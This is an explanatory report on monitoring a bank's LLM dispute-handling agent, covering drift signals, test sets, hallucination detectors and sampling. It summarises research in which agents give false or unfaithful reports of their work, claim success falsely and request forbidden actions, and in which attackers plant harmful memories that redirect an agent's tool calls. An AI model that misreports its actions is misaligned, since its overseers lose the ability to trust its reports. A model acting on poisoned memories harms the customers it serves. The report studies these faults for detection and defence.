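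The bank should therefore compare step counts within one type of dispute and investigate a fall as well as a rise. It will probably learn more from the steps themselves than from their number. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two agents that worked on the same one-line bug in 37 and 36 actions. One made a single edit, ran checks and solved the problem, while the other made 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed. Across the study, agents that gathered context before editing and put more effort into checking their work succeeded more often.

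To find such patterns, they turned each run into a string of symbols. Each symbol recorded an action and its result, so a clean edit and an edit that caused an error had different symbols. The bank could do the same, with one symbol for a successful transaction lookup, another for a failed one, and others for reading the policy, filing and replying. It could then track the share of cases in which the agent files before it reads the policy. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes rules like this, which work on explicit patterns, from monitors that use a language model to judge a trace against the purpose of the task. Some faults require the second kind of monitor. For example, looking up a customer's address is normal in a dispute about a missing parcel but odd in one about a subscription.

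Escalation and override rates can change because an agent's users or their tasks have changed, even if the agent hasn't. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reasonably calls a rising escalation rate an early warning that an agent has become less capable, but harder tasks can also raise the rate. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, apparently because experienced users let it run and stepped in when it needed redirecting.

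Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the largest group, people supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, they found the agent slow or excessive, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone. If the bank's staff record a reason whenever they overrule the agent, the bank can count corrections separately from other overrides. It also needs to know how many decisions the staff reviewed, because overrides will fall if reviewers stop looking closely.

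Averages can hide a change in the longest or most expensive cases. The median Claude Code turn stayed at around 45 seconds for months, while the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic could not separate the causes, which might include more ambitious tasks and growing trust. The dispute desk would benefit from charting the most expensive 1% of cases separately, and from measuring them in tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) rather than pounds, because price changes don't affect token counts.

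A signal that stays flat can be suspicious. When the bank cuts its time limit from 120 days to 90, refusals ought to rise. If they don't, the agent has probably not received the new policy.

### The same cases every week

The signals so far all reflect changes in both the agent and its customers. The fixed test set is the only routine signal that holds the inputs constant. Every Monday the bank might give the live agent the same 300 disputes with known answers, using a copy of the filing system so that it files nothing real. Because the disputes stay the same, any change in the results must come from the model, its instructions, its documents, its tools or chance.

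Repeated runs help separate chance from the other causes. If the agent got a case right ten times out of ten at approval and now gets it right only four times, something has changed, whereas a drop to nine would be unremarkable. Repetition matters because serious errors are rare. At a 2% error rate, 300 representative cases contain about six failures, and a rise to 3% adds only three. The bank should also check which cases changed, not only the total.

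Some cheaper checks with fixed inputs need no known answers, because they only detect whether the underlying model has changed. *You've Changed* (2025) sends the same prompts at different times and compares the distributions of features in the resulting text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requests one output token and records the probabilities that the API reports for the most likely candidates. It repeats this many times on two dates, then applies a permutation test to the difference between the averages. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also aims to keep the cost of such checks low enough for regular use. A bank could run one of these checks every hour and run the full test set only when the check raises an alarm. These checks don't measure whether the new model is worse at disputes, and they will miss a stale policy document or a broken lookup.

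### Test sets that no longer resemble the work

A test set's answers can still be correct when its cases no longer represent the agent's work. If the bank built its 300 cases when 10% of disputes concerned subscriptions, the score will look too good once subscriptions reach 20%.

Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026) describe ProxyDrift, a system for measuring this gap, in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*. Microsoft uses it in an office software suite with hundreds of millions of users, where privacy rules stop engineers from reading people's requests. Instead, a language model inside the protected environment labels each request. The labels currently cover 21 dimensions, including what the user wants done, how formal the request is, and how long the output should be. Only these labels leave the protected environment, and the system totals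 them daily.

For each dimension, ProxyDrift measures the distance between the mix of labels in live traffic and the mix in the test set. It also reshuffles the test set's shares among the categories 50,000 times and takes the average distance that results. The alignment score is:

1 − (actual distance ÷ average shuffled distance)

A score of 1 means the test set has the same mix as live traffic, and 0 means it resembles live traffic no better than a random reshuffle would. The overall score is an average across dimensions, weighted by experts. The system gives less weight to dimensions that largely repeat each other.

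Levit and colleagues compared an existing test set for creating Excel files with a week of traffic from April 2026. The test set scored 0.284 in this comparison, while about 1,000 artificial sets of labels, generated to have the same statistical pattern as the traffic, scored 0.917. To make a new test set, they had a language model turn labels like these into requests. An LLM judge graded the Excel agent's accuracy at 3.71 out of 5 on the new test set, compared with 4.29 on the old one, and its reliability at 3.44, compared with 3.85.

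The drop in grades is good evidence that the choice of test cases can inflate an agent's grades, but weaker evidence that test sets become less representative over time. Staff built the old set to cover the product's functions, not to match its traffic, so it may never have resembled real use. The score of 0.917 is unsurprising, since the new set copied the statistics that the score measures. The grades came from an LLM judge, not from ground truth.

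The labels also helped engineers find a fault. Users gave more negative feedback than average on spreadsheet questions that depended on formulas, filters, charts or cell styling, although none of the four differences was significant at the 5% level. The engineers found that the software was dropping some of this information to save space. When they restored it and reran 20 failed requests, eight succeeded.

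A bank can usually read its own customers' letters, but labels would still help it compare its test set with live cases every month. When it adds new cases to the test set, it should keep a core of old ones and run the old and new versions of the set side by side for a while. Otherwise it might mistake harder test cases for a worse agent.

### Test sets that leak

A test set leaks when information about its cases gets into the system under test. The provider might train a later model on published questions, or the bank's own team might leak the cases while trying to improve the agent. If the agent fails eight test cases and the team adds instructions for those eight, the score rises the next Monday, but the agent may be no better at the thousands of similar disputes outside the set.

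*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a drift detector for programming agents that uses embeddings to compare each user request with two lists of sentences, one describing good working habits and the other known mistakes. The detector averages the similarity scores of the three closest matches from each list and subtracts the "mistake" average from the "good" one. If the difference falls below −0.032, or if any single mistake matches closely enough, the detector adds a warning to the agent's instructions. Wang set the thresholds using 100 invented requests, half good and half bad.

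The detector was judged by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random bad request as worse than a random good one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The first version, which used maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", scored 0.51. Rewriting the maxims as concrete first-person sentences raised the score to 0.79, and a better embedding model raised it to 0.84. Wang then added ten sentences to the list of mistakes, based on the requests that the detector had misclassified. The score on the same 100 requests rose to 0.92.

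Wang acknowledges that this last figure does not measure how well the detector would do on new requests. The paper's abstract reports an AUC of 0.83 on separate requests from real sessions, labelled by a language model, but the section on that test lists the results as still to come. For now, the evidence for the detector's accuracy comes from the 100 invented requests.

A more basic limitation is that the score depends only on what the user writes, so the detector will miss cases where a sensible request leads the agent to do something foolish. The warnings also made little difference to behaviour. Across six models and 20 bad requests, the average behaviour score was 0.830 without the warning and 0.840 with it, a difference well within chance. Resistance to inventing past agreements did improve significantly, from 0.800 to 0.871, but it was one of four behaviours tested, and four tests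 of a warning with no effect would produce at least one significant result almost a fifth of the time.

The bank can limit leaks by keeping a second set of cases that the agent's developers never see. Once the developers have used a case to fix the agent, that case belongs in their set.

### Changing one memory at a time

The fixed test set also misses faults in the agent's stored notes, even large ones. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), biased memories degraded between 38% and 83% of tool calls, depending on the model, while neutral memories degraded between 5% and 12%. This difference shows that the content of the notes, not merely their presence, caused most of the degradation.

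Emptying an agent's whole memory and rerunning a case can show that some note in it is to blame. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies which one. It stops a recorded task just before an action, when the agent has retrieved, say, four notes. It then runs the rest of the task once unchanged and once for each note, with the suspicious part of that note rewritten and everything else held constant. If the agent chooses a different tool after a rewrite, or an attack that had succeeded now fails, the rewritten note was responsible. It repeats each comparison three times and takes the majority result, because agents vary from run to run.

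All these replays are too slow to run while a customer waits, so Pan and colleagues use them to train a smaller language model. This model predicts from the situation before an action whether each memory will mislead the agent. The smaller model added about 1.5 seconds per task, while direct replay took roughly 20 times as long.

They tested the detector on three benchmarks in which attackers plant harmful memories. With one recent model as the agent, and a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless memories, it caught 67%, 73% and 55% of the harmful ones. The best alternative, Claude Opus 5 with a few worked examples, caught 53%, 56% and 40%. In a separate experiment, rewriting the flagged memories cut the success rate of one type of attack from 46.7% to 5.3%. The agent also completed more of its proper tasks.

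Harmful memories were rare, so the flags are less reliable than they appear from these figures. On the hardest benchmark, about 41 in every 1,000 memories were harmful. At the 10% threshold, the detector would catch 23 of them and wrongly flag 96 harmless ones, so about four in five flags would be wrong. That may be acceptable if the system only rewrites a suspicious line, but reviewing every flag by hand would be tiresome.

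The experiments used planted attacks, but the dispute desk is more likely to have an honest mistake in the agent's notes, such as a remark that a certain merchant never replies. The method also changes one memory at a time, so it can miss two notes that cause an error only in combination. The bank can use the replays without the trained detector. When a decision looks odd, staff can rerun the case overnight, altering one retrieved note at a time, and delete the note that changed the outcome.

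### Change is not the same as harm

Du Pisanie and colleagues state that the measures they review detect a change in customers and do not examine its effect on a scorecard's predictions. At the dispute desk, a large change in the mix of disputes can leave the agent's error rate unchanged. Suppose unrecognised charges fall from 60% of disputes to 30%, and missing goods rise from 30% to 60%. PSI is 0.42, far into the range that suggests rebuilding the model. But the agent makes serious errors on 1% of disputes of each type, so the shift leaves its overall error rate at 2%.

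A harmful change can also be too gradual to notice, especially if the bank compares each week with the one before. Suppose subscription cases start at 10% of disputes and grow by half a percentage point a week. PSI between one week and the next stays below 0.0003, which is too small to distinguish from chance even with 10,000 cases. After twenty weeks, subscription cases make up 20% of disputes and the error rate has reached 3%. A comparison with the original baseline would have shown the shift, so it is worth keeping that baseline even after adopting a newer one.

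Harm can also occur when neither the letters nor the agent has changed. If the bank cuts its 120-day limit to 90 days and the agent keeps applying the old limit, it starts making mistakes without any change in its behaviour.

These signals also do not reveal errors that are already part of the baseline, such as the agent's promise of a refund within five days. Somebody has to compare that promise with the bank's policy to find the error.

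## Which signals show that an agent is confidently wrong?

The bank needs signals that apply to a single reply to catch errors present since launch, such as the promise of a refund within five days. Some signals measure the model's own uncertainty, while others compare the reply with outside evidence, such as the policy document or the record of tool calls. Outside evidence matters because a model can produce a false statement with no measurable uncertainty.

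### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident falsehoods to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but a person's name doesn't predict their birthday. If the text mentions a birthday once or never, the model has little basis for telling the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

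Their proof compares writing statements with an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid and invalid when half are of each kind. If a model's probabilities sort badly, the model must also write badly:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − miscalibration

The second term is small when a question has many possible wrong answers, and the third is small because pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards calibration. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

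Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores zero. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is nine points at t = 0.9. With that penalty, answering at 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should abstain. At 95% confidence the expected score is 0.5, so it should answer. The bank could grade its own test set this way, giving zero when the agent passes a case to staff.

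*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all the questions and got over three quarters of them wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained more and made far fewer errors.

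*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a model only computes the next token and never chooses whether to answer, so incentives can change the style of its output but not the need to produce some. This objection seems weak, since "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and GPT-5-mini produced it more often than o4-mini did. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the better criticism that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate the two by experiment.

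Missing knowledge also can't explain why errors come in runs. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied long answers from open models. A claim that followed an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest Qwen3 model, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter version. The larger models made fewer errors at the start of an answer, but their error rate rose more steeply as the answer went on. Once a model writes a false statement, it becomes part of the text the model continues from.

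Current models still guess, though less than those of 2025. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that the Google model's 4.2% rate on factual questions was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports a best score of 92.4% on a Google DeepMind test of whether models get easy questions right every time.

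### Token probabilities

A model writes one token at a time and gives every candidate token a probability. If the API reports these probabilities, software can average their logarithms over a reply of N tokens:

(1/N) × Σ ln P(token | everything before it)

A low average token log-probability suggests uncertainty. The average takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already produced the log-probabilities. Only some closed APIs report them, and a provider can change its policy. OpenAI withheld them for GPT-4 at first and later made them available.

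However, the average mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. "Your refund will arrive within five days" and "Expect your money in five days" mean the same thing but split the probability between them, so the average can suggest doubt about the facts when only the wording is uncertain. Post-training can also make the probabilities less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

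### Stated confidence

The bank can instead ask the agent to attach a percentage to each decision, which works through any API. To find out whether the percentages mean anything, it needs ground truth for a sample of decisions. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It groups decisions by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the decisions:

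ECE = Σ (decisions in group ÷ all decisions) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose investigators check 1,000 subscription disputes, on which the agent makes serious errors 11% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Decisions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 570 | 95% | 4 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 300 | 255 | 85% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 100 | 65 | 65% | 5 | 0.5 |
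| **ECE** | **1,000** | **890** | | | **4.4** |

Although the ECE was only 4.4 points, 30 of the decisions the agent made at 99% confidence were wrong, when that confidence level implied six errors. If staff reviewed every decision below 99%, they would read 400 cases and find 80 of the 110 errors, but miss those 30.

An agent that stated 89% confidence for all of these decisions would have an ECE of zero, although its scores would be useless for finding errors. The Brier score avoids this problem by averaging (confidence − outcome)² over all decisions, where the outcome is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The agent in the table scores 0.091, which beats the 0.098 of the agent that always states 89%, because its confidence carries some information. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, add that ECE depends on where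 the analyst draws the boundaries between groups, and that moving them can reverse the ranking of two methods.

Most evidence suggests that a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, ChatGPT-5 was the most accurate model tested, but its confidence did not correlate significantly with correctness. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search and similar tools, which return noisy evidence, systematically made agents overconfident. A dispute agent may likewise state high confidence because it has retrieved a long policy document, even if the document doesn't answer the question.

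Training can make an agent's stated confidence more reliable. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded an agent for stating confidence that matched the outcome of the whole task. In simulated household tasks, ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the agent's success rate. On recorded runs from three simulated environments, the AUC of its confidence rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. But the agent ran on a small open model, and a bank that rents a closed model usually can't retrain it this way.

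### Why confidence in each step misleads

An agent may accurately report 99% confidence at every step of a twenty-step case, yet have only about an 82% chance of getting the whole case right if the steps are independent.

Multiplying the scores gives the right answer only if failures are independent. Lin and colleagues show this with an agent that takes two steps, each of which succeeds half the time. A stated confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated for both steps, and the product is 25%. If both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, however, the task succeeds 50% of the time. If one step needs heads and the other tails, it never succeeds. For twenty steps at 99%, the true figure can lie anywhere between 80%, if no two failures ever fall in the same case, and 99%, if they always fall together. (An agent that notices and repairs a failed step can do better still.)

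In dispute handling, failures probably cluster within a case. An agent that looks up the wrong transaction will then compare the wrong date with the policy and quote the wrong amount. The bank should therefore ask the agent for its confidence in the whole case and compare that with the final outcome.

Monitoring should also keep early and late confidence readings apart. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that pooling all the readings hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run. In the same tests, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) criticizes existing methods for typically judging confidence from the last action alone, and proposes using the probabilities from the entire run.

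### Disagreement among repeated answers

A model that is guessing will often guess differently the next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measure that ignores differences in wording:

1. Ask the model the same question about ten times, with the usual randomness in its choice of words.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second language model can judge this.
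3. Calculate the share p of answers in each group.
4. Compute the entropy of the shares:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Suppose a customer asks how long they have to send a receipt. Of ten answers, five mean ten days, three mean fourteen days and two mean thirty days. The semantic entropy is:

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural. The maximum for ten answers is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, when no two agree.

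If all ten answers promise a refund within five days, they form one group with a share of 1. Since ln 1 = 0, the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be if all ten answers were correct. The measure detects only inconsistency, so it can miss errors that a model repeats because it has learned something false or reads the same outdated document each time.

The full method weights each answer by its token probabilities, while the version above only counts answers. The simpler version performs about as well and works through a closed API. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using models from 2023 such as LLaMA 2. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79 for separating wrong answers from right ones, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as different. For longer texts, the researchers split a passage into single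 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions. They state that the method does not address errors a model makes systematically.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer. They tested several detectors on four open models, using science and trivia questions. The table shows the range of AUCs across models and question sets.

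| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

Semantic entropy was the best of these detectors on errors that vary, but it performed close to chance on errors that repeat. As models grew larger, they made fewer errors that vary, while the number that repeat stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that pattern continues in today's much larger models, repeated errors now make up a larger share of all errors.

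Later results are also mixed. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUC of only 0.60, while a detector that combined it with 30 other features reached 0.82. Chakrabarti found that when false claims came in a run, semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the later ones than on the first. Nearly four times as many false claims were in later positions as in first position. A long reply to a customer could therefore contain one detectable false claim followed by several that look certain.

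Rewording the question or asking a second model can catch some of the errors that repeat. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that rewording a question without changing its meaning corrects some errors, while others persist through every rewording. (It calls the persistent errors "confabulations", but Farquhar and colleagues use that word for arbitrary errors, so the term is best avoided.) Tan and colleagues found that, among the questions on which one Qwen model made self-consistent errors, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. A second model won't help if the bank gives both models the same outdated policy, because they will repeat the same mistake.

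Running an agent repeatedly takes a lot of computation. Ten runs of each of 10,000 weekly cases would mean 100,000 runs, all on a copy of the filing system. Reusing the recorded tool results and repeating only the final decision takes less computation, but it will miss disagreement about what to look up. The results are easy to group because the decision is to file, refuse or pass the case to staff.

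### Checking claims against sources

The bank can look for evidence outside the model. A source-support check takes the reply apart and compares it with what the agent retrieved:

1. Split the reply into single claims.
2. For each claim, find the relevant passages in the stored documents and tool results.
3. Have an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, label the claim as supported, contradicted or neither.
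4. Flag every claim that lacks support.

The promise of a refund within five days would fail this check every time the agent made it, including the first. The check works with a closed model.

The sources should also include tool results. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, includes a class of errors in which an agent plans properly and calls the right tool but then misreads or distorts the result. For example, a dispute agent might receive a transaction dated 3 April and write 4 March, an error that a check against the policy alone would miss. The same method can test what the agent sends to its tools. A rubric in *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) checks whether each value in a tool call appears in the conversation or follows reasonably from it, which would catch an invented account number before it reaches the filing system.

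The check overlooks errors in the source itself, and it depends on a model that can also hallucinate. *HalluScan* (2026) points out this risk, along with the extra cost of using a language model as a checker.

Small false-alarm rates also add up over a long trace. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a paper on industrial agents, flags a whole run if any step contains a hallucination. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, independently of each other, 33% of faultless twenty-step runs will be flagged (1 − 0.98^20). It makes sense to check only claims that could cost the customer money, such as dates, amounts, deadlines and promises.

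### Checking claims against the tool log

The bank can check statements such as "I have filed your dispute" against its own records. To do this, it would extract each claim about an action, find the matching tool call, and confirm that the call succeeded and concerned the right customer, transaction and amount.

The best recent test of this approach is *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026). Yang, He and colleagues checked 435 reports that programming agents had written for real developers against the agents' records. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. The researchers also built a detector on GPT-6 Astra, which received the report, the preceding trace and instructions based on common kinds of false claim. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of the faithful ones. The same model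 with only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims caught 60% and wrongly flagged about 4%.

The results are good and come from a current model doing real work, but the agents wrote software and did not deal with customers. The researchers' own annotations served as ground truth, and the detector's instructions came from earlier cases in the same collection of conversations, which may have improved its results.

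The detector's flags were right 91% of the time in a study where roughly a fifth of the claims were unfaithful, but a smaller share would be right if false claims were rarer. Suppose the dispute agent makes 10,000 claims a week about its actions, and 1% are false. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the detector would catch 87 of the 100 false claims and wrongly flag about 220 true ones, so about seven in ten flags would be wrong. Reviewing about 300 flags would still be far less work than checking all 10,000 claims.

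The bank can check the most important claims without a language model. A short program can look up whether the disputes database contains an entry for this customer, transaction and amount. Fixed rules are also less likely to accept unsupported claims. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) had a language model judge claims that their matching rules could not settle, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims they found unsupported.

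A successful call in the log doesn't always prove that the agent did what it claims. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". The dispute agent could similarly file a valid dispute against the wrong one of two £45 charges. A program that checks only for a successful filing would approve this, so it should also compare the details.

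The log may also disagree with the system it describes. *AgentEval* (2026) gives an example in which an agent requested a forbidden action and the system refused it. Nothing changed, so a record of requests alone would have been misleading. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' claims with logs, final states and output files, and found a contradiction in 13 of 33 runs that delivered a result. It also notes that a completed log entry does not show that the system reached the intended state. Even a tamper-proof log can be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The bank should therefore treat the disputes database as the final authority and use the agent's log to explain any mismatch.

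Reconciliation also starts from what the agent reports, so it can miss what the agent leaves out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined 5,851 programming sessions and found that the final report referred to only about one action in eleven. Most omissions are harmless, since few people want to read about every file an agent opened. But if the dispute agent closes a second claim and doesn't mention it, the bank will find out only if it also checks that each important action in the log appears in the message the customer received.

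If the bank can't query the final state, it can check the wording of the reply. Advani trained a simple classifier on word frequencies in simulated customer-service conversations. When it flagged the most suspicious 10%, it caught 72% of the false reports of success, and half of its flags were correct. The best language-model judge caught 13% at the same flag rate. But the classifier learned the vocabulary of its subject, so its AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.85 on new tasks of the same kinds to about 0.7 when it moved between airline and retail conversations. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new field, its AUC recovered to about 0.8. Advani recommends using the classifier only to choose which cases people should review, and checking the system's state directly where the stakes are higher.

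### Probes of internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether the answer is wrong. To build one, researchers collect answers they know to be right or wrong, save the activations for each, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. Once trained, the probe adds very little computation to each reply.

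Probes can detect some errors that repeat. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, probes had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors when the training and test questions came from the same set, well above semantic entropy. The AUC fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 when the test questions came from a different set. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reported a much larger drop, with detectors performing almost at random outside their training data. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes trained on long answers worked nearly as well on short ones, but probes trained on short answers did less well on long ones. A bank would have to train a probe on its own letters and replies, then test it again whenever the mix of cases changed.

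Researchers also disagree about whether probes beat simpler signals. Tan and colleagues' probes did better than token probabilities. But in *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that output confidence detected errors better than probes in every model above 410 million parameters. They think the main advantage of a probe is that it can give a warning before the model writes anything. Their attempts to correct errors by adjusting the activations failed in all seven models.

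Probes need access to the model's internals, which a closed API does not give. Tan and colleagues partly got round this by running the first model's answers through a second, open model and training a probe on the second model's activations. For answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for a probe on the Qwen model itself. However, the Llama model was ten times the size of the Qwen model. A bank that rents a frontier model would have to use an open model that is probably weaker than the agent, and probes on smaller second models, when used alone, did slightly worse than the probe on the original model.

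### Ranking the signals for the dispute agent

For a bank that rents a closed model, the evidence supports roughly this order:

| Rank | Signal | Closed API? | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims against the tool log and database | Yes | Full traces and access to the disputes database | Bad decisions that the agent carries out and reports accurately |
| 2 | Claims against retrieved sources | Yes | Stored copies of documents and tool results | Errors in the sources |
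| 3 | Disagreement among repeated answers | Yes | Several runs of each case | Errors that repeat |
| 4 | Token probabilities | Only if the provider reports them | Probabilities stored with each reply | Errors the model finds likely |
| 5 | Stated confidence | Yes | A sample with ground truth, to test calibration | Errors made with high confidence |
| 6 | Activation probes | No | Model weights and labelled examples | Errors unlike those in training |

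The tool log ranks first because false claims about actions are common, the bank already has the evidence to check them, and the detection rates come from a current model checking real work. Source checks have less direct evidence to support them, but they rank second because they can catch an unsupported promise no matter how often the agent repeats it, which no measure of the model's uncertainty can do reliably. The order of third and fourth place is less clear because semantic entropy did poorly on the *BEACON* benchmark. Where the provider reports token probabilities, the bank might record them for every case and save repeated runs for expensive or unusual disputes. Probes rank last only because the bank can't use them on a rented model. With an open model and plenty of labelled disputes, they would probably rank third.

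Some errors would pass all of these checks, such as filing a 100-day-old dispute under the outdated 120-day policy. The database confirms the filing, the reply agrees with the retrieved policy, ten repeated runs reach the same decision, and the token probabilities and stated confidence are high. An investigator who knows the current limit would see the mistake at once, but none of the signals would prompt the bank to send the case for review.

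## How can the error rate be known when most outputs are never checked?

Investigators can read only about 500 of the bank's 10,000 weekly disputes. If they choose those cases at random, including ones that no signal has flagged, they can estimate the agent's error rate and work out how far off the estimate might be. An LLM judge could grade all 10,000, but when the agent's serious errors are rare, the judge's grading mistakes can outnumber them.

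### Outcomes that arrive late or never

When the agent files a dispute, the merchant may take weeks or months to respond. The bank may therefore learn in June how well its agent worked in March, and the provider may have replaced the model by then. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated an alarm that relied on correct answers. The alarm went off soon after performance fell if the answers arrived immediately. It never went off when they arrived a month late, but that delay took up 18 of the simulation's 20 steps.

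When the agent refuses a dispute, the bank never contacts the merchant, so there may be no outcome unless the customer complains. Suppose the agent files 7,000 disputes in a week, 60 of them wrongly, and refuses 3,000, 140 of them wrongly. The merchants' responses can reveal only the 60 wrong filings, which suggests an error rate of 0.9% (60 of 7,000) when the true rate is 2% (200 of 10,000), and waiting longer won't correct the estimate. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) makes the general point that late outcomes make an estimate out of date, and that the estimate is also biased if the agent's decision or the right answer affects which outcomes arrive.

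Some monitoring software estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence while it waits for real outcomes. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), these estimates are typically too optimistic after the right answers change. The bank's right answers changed when it cut its time limit to 90 days. It is safer for investigators to decide a random sample of cases themselves, without waiting. The bank can later check their decisions against the real outcomes.

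### What a random sample can show

Suppose investigators read 300 random cases and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 1%. For a sample of n cases with no errors, this upper bound is approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

For this agent, a sample with no serious errors should raise suspicion. At the approved rate of 2%, only about one in 400 random samples of 300 cases would have none. The agent may have improved, but the investigators may also have been careless, or someone may have left the difficult cases out of the sample.

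A more likely result is something like 10 errors in 500 cases. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit such a result. With observed rate p, sample size n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The error rate can be estimated by checking a random sample of outputs. If 10 of 500 sampled outputs contain errors, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 1.1% to 3.6%. *Position* (2025), a paper on small evaluation sets, recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals over the usual normal approximation, which can fail badly in small samples.

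The interval contains both the approved rate of 2% and the tolerance of 3%, so the sample can't show whether the agent is within tolerance. The interval's width depends almost entirely on the 500 cases read, not on the 10,000 they came from. At the same observed rate of 2%, investigators would need to read about 1,120 cases to bring the upper end below 3%. The bank could combine two or three weeks of samples if the agent and its work have not changed in the meantime.

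### Reading more of the risky cases

Subscription disputes make up 10% of cases but more than half of the serious errors, so investigators may want to read more of them. Suppose they read 250 of the week's 1,000 subscription disputes and 250 of the 9,000 other cases, and find 28 errors in the first group and three in the second. The raw rate of 31/500, or 6.2%, greatly overstates the overall error rate because half the sample came from the riskiest tenth of the cases.

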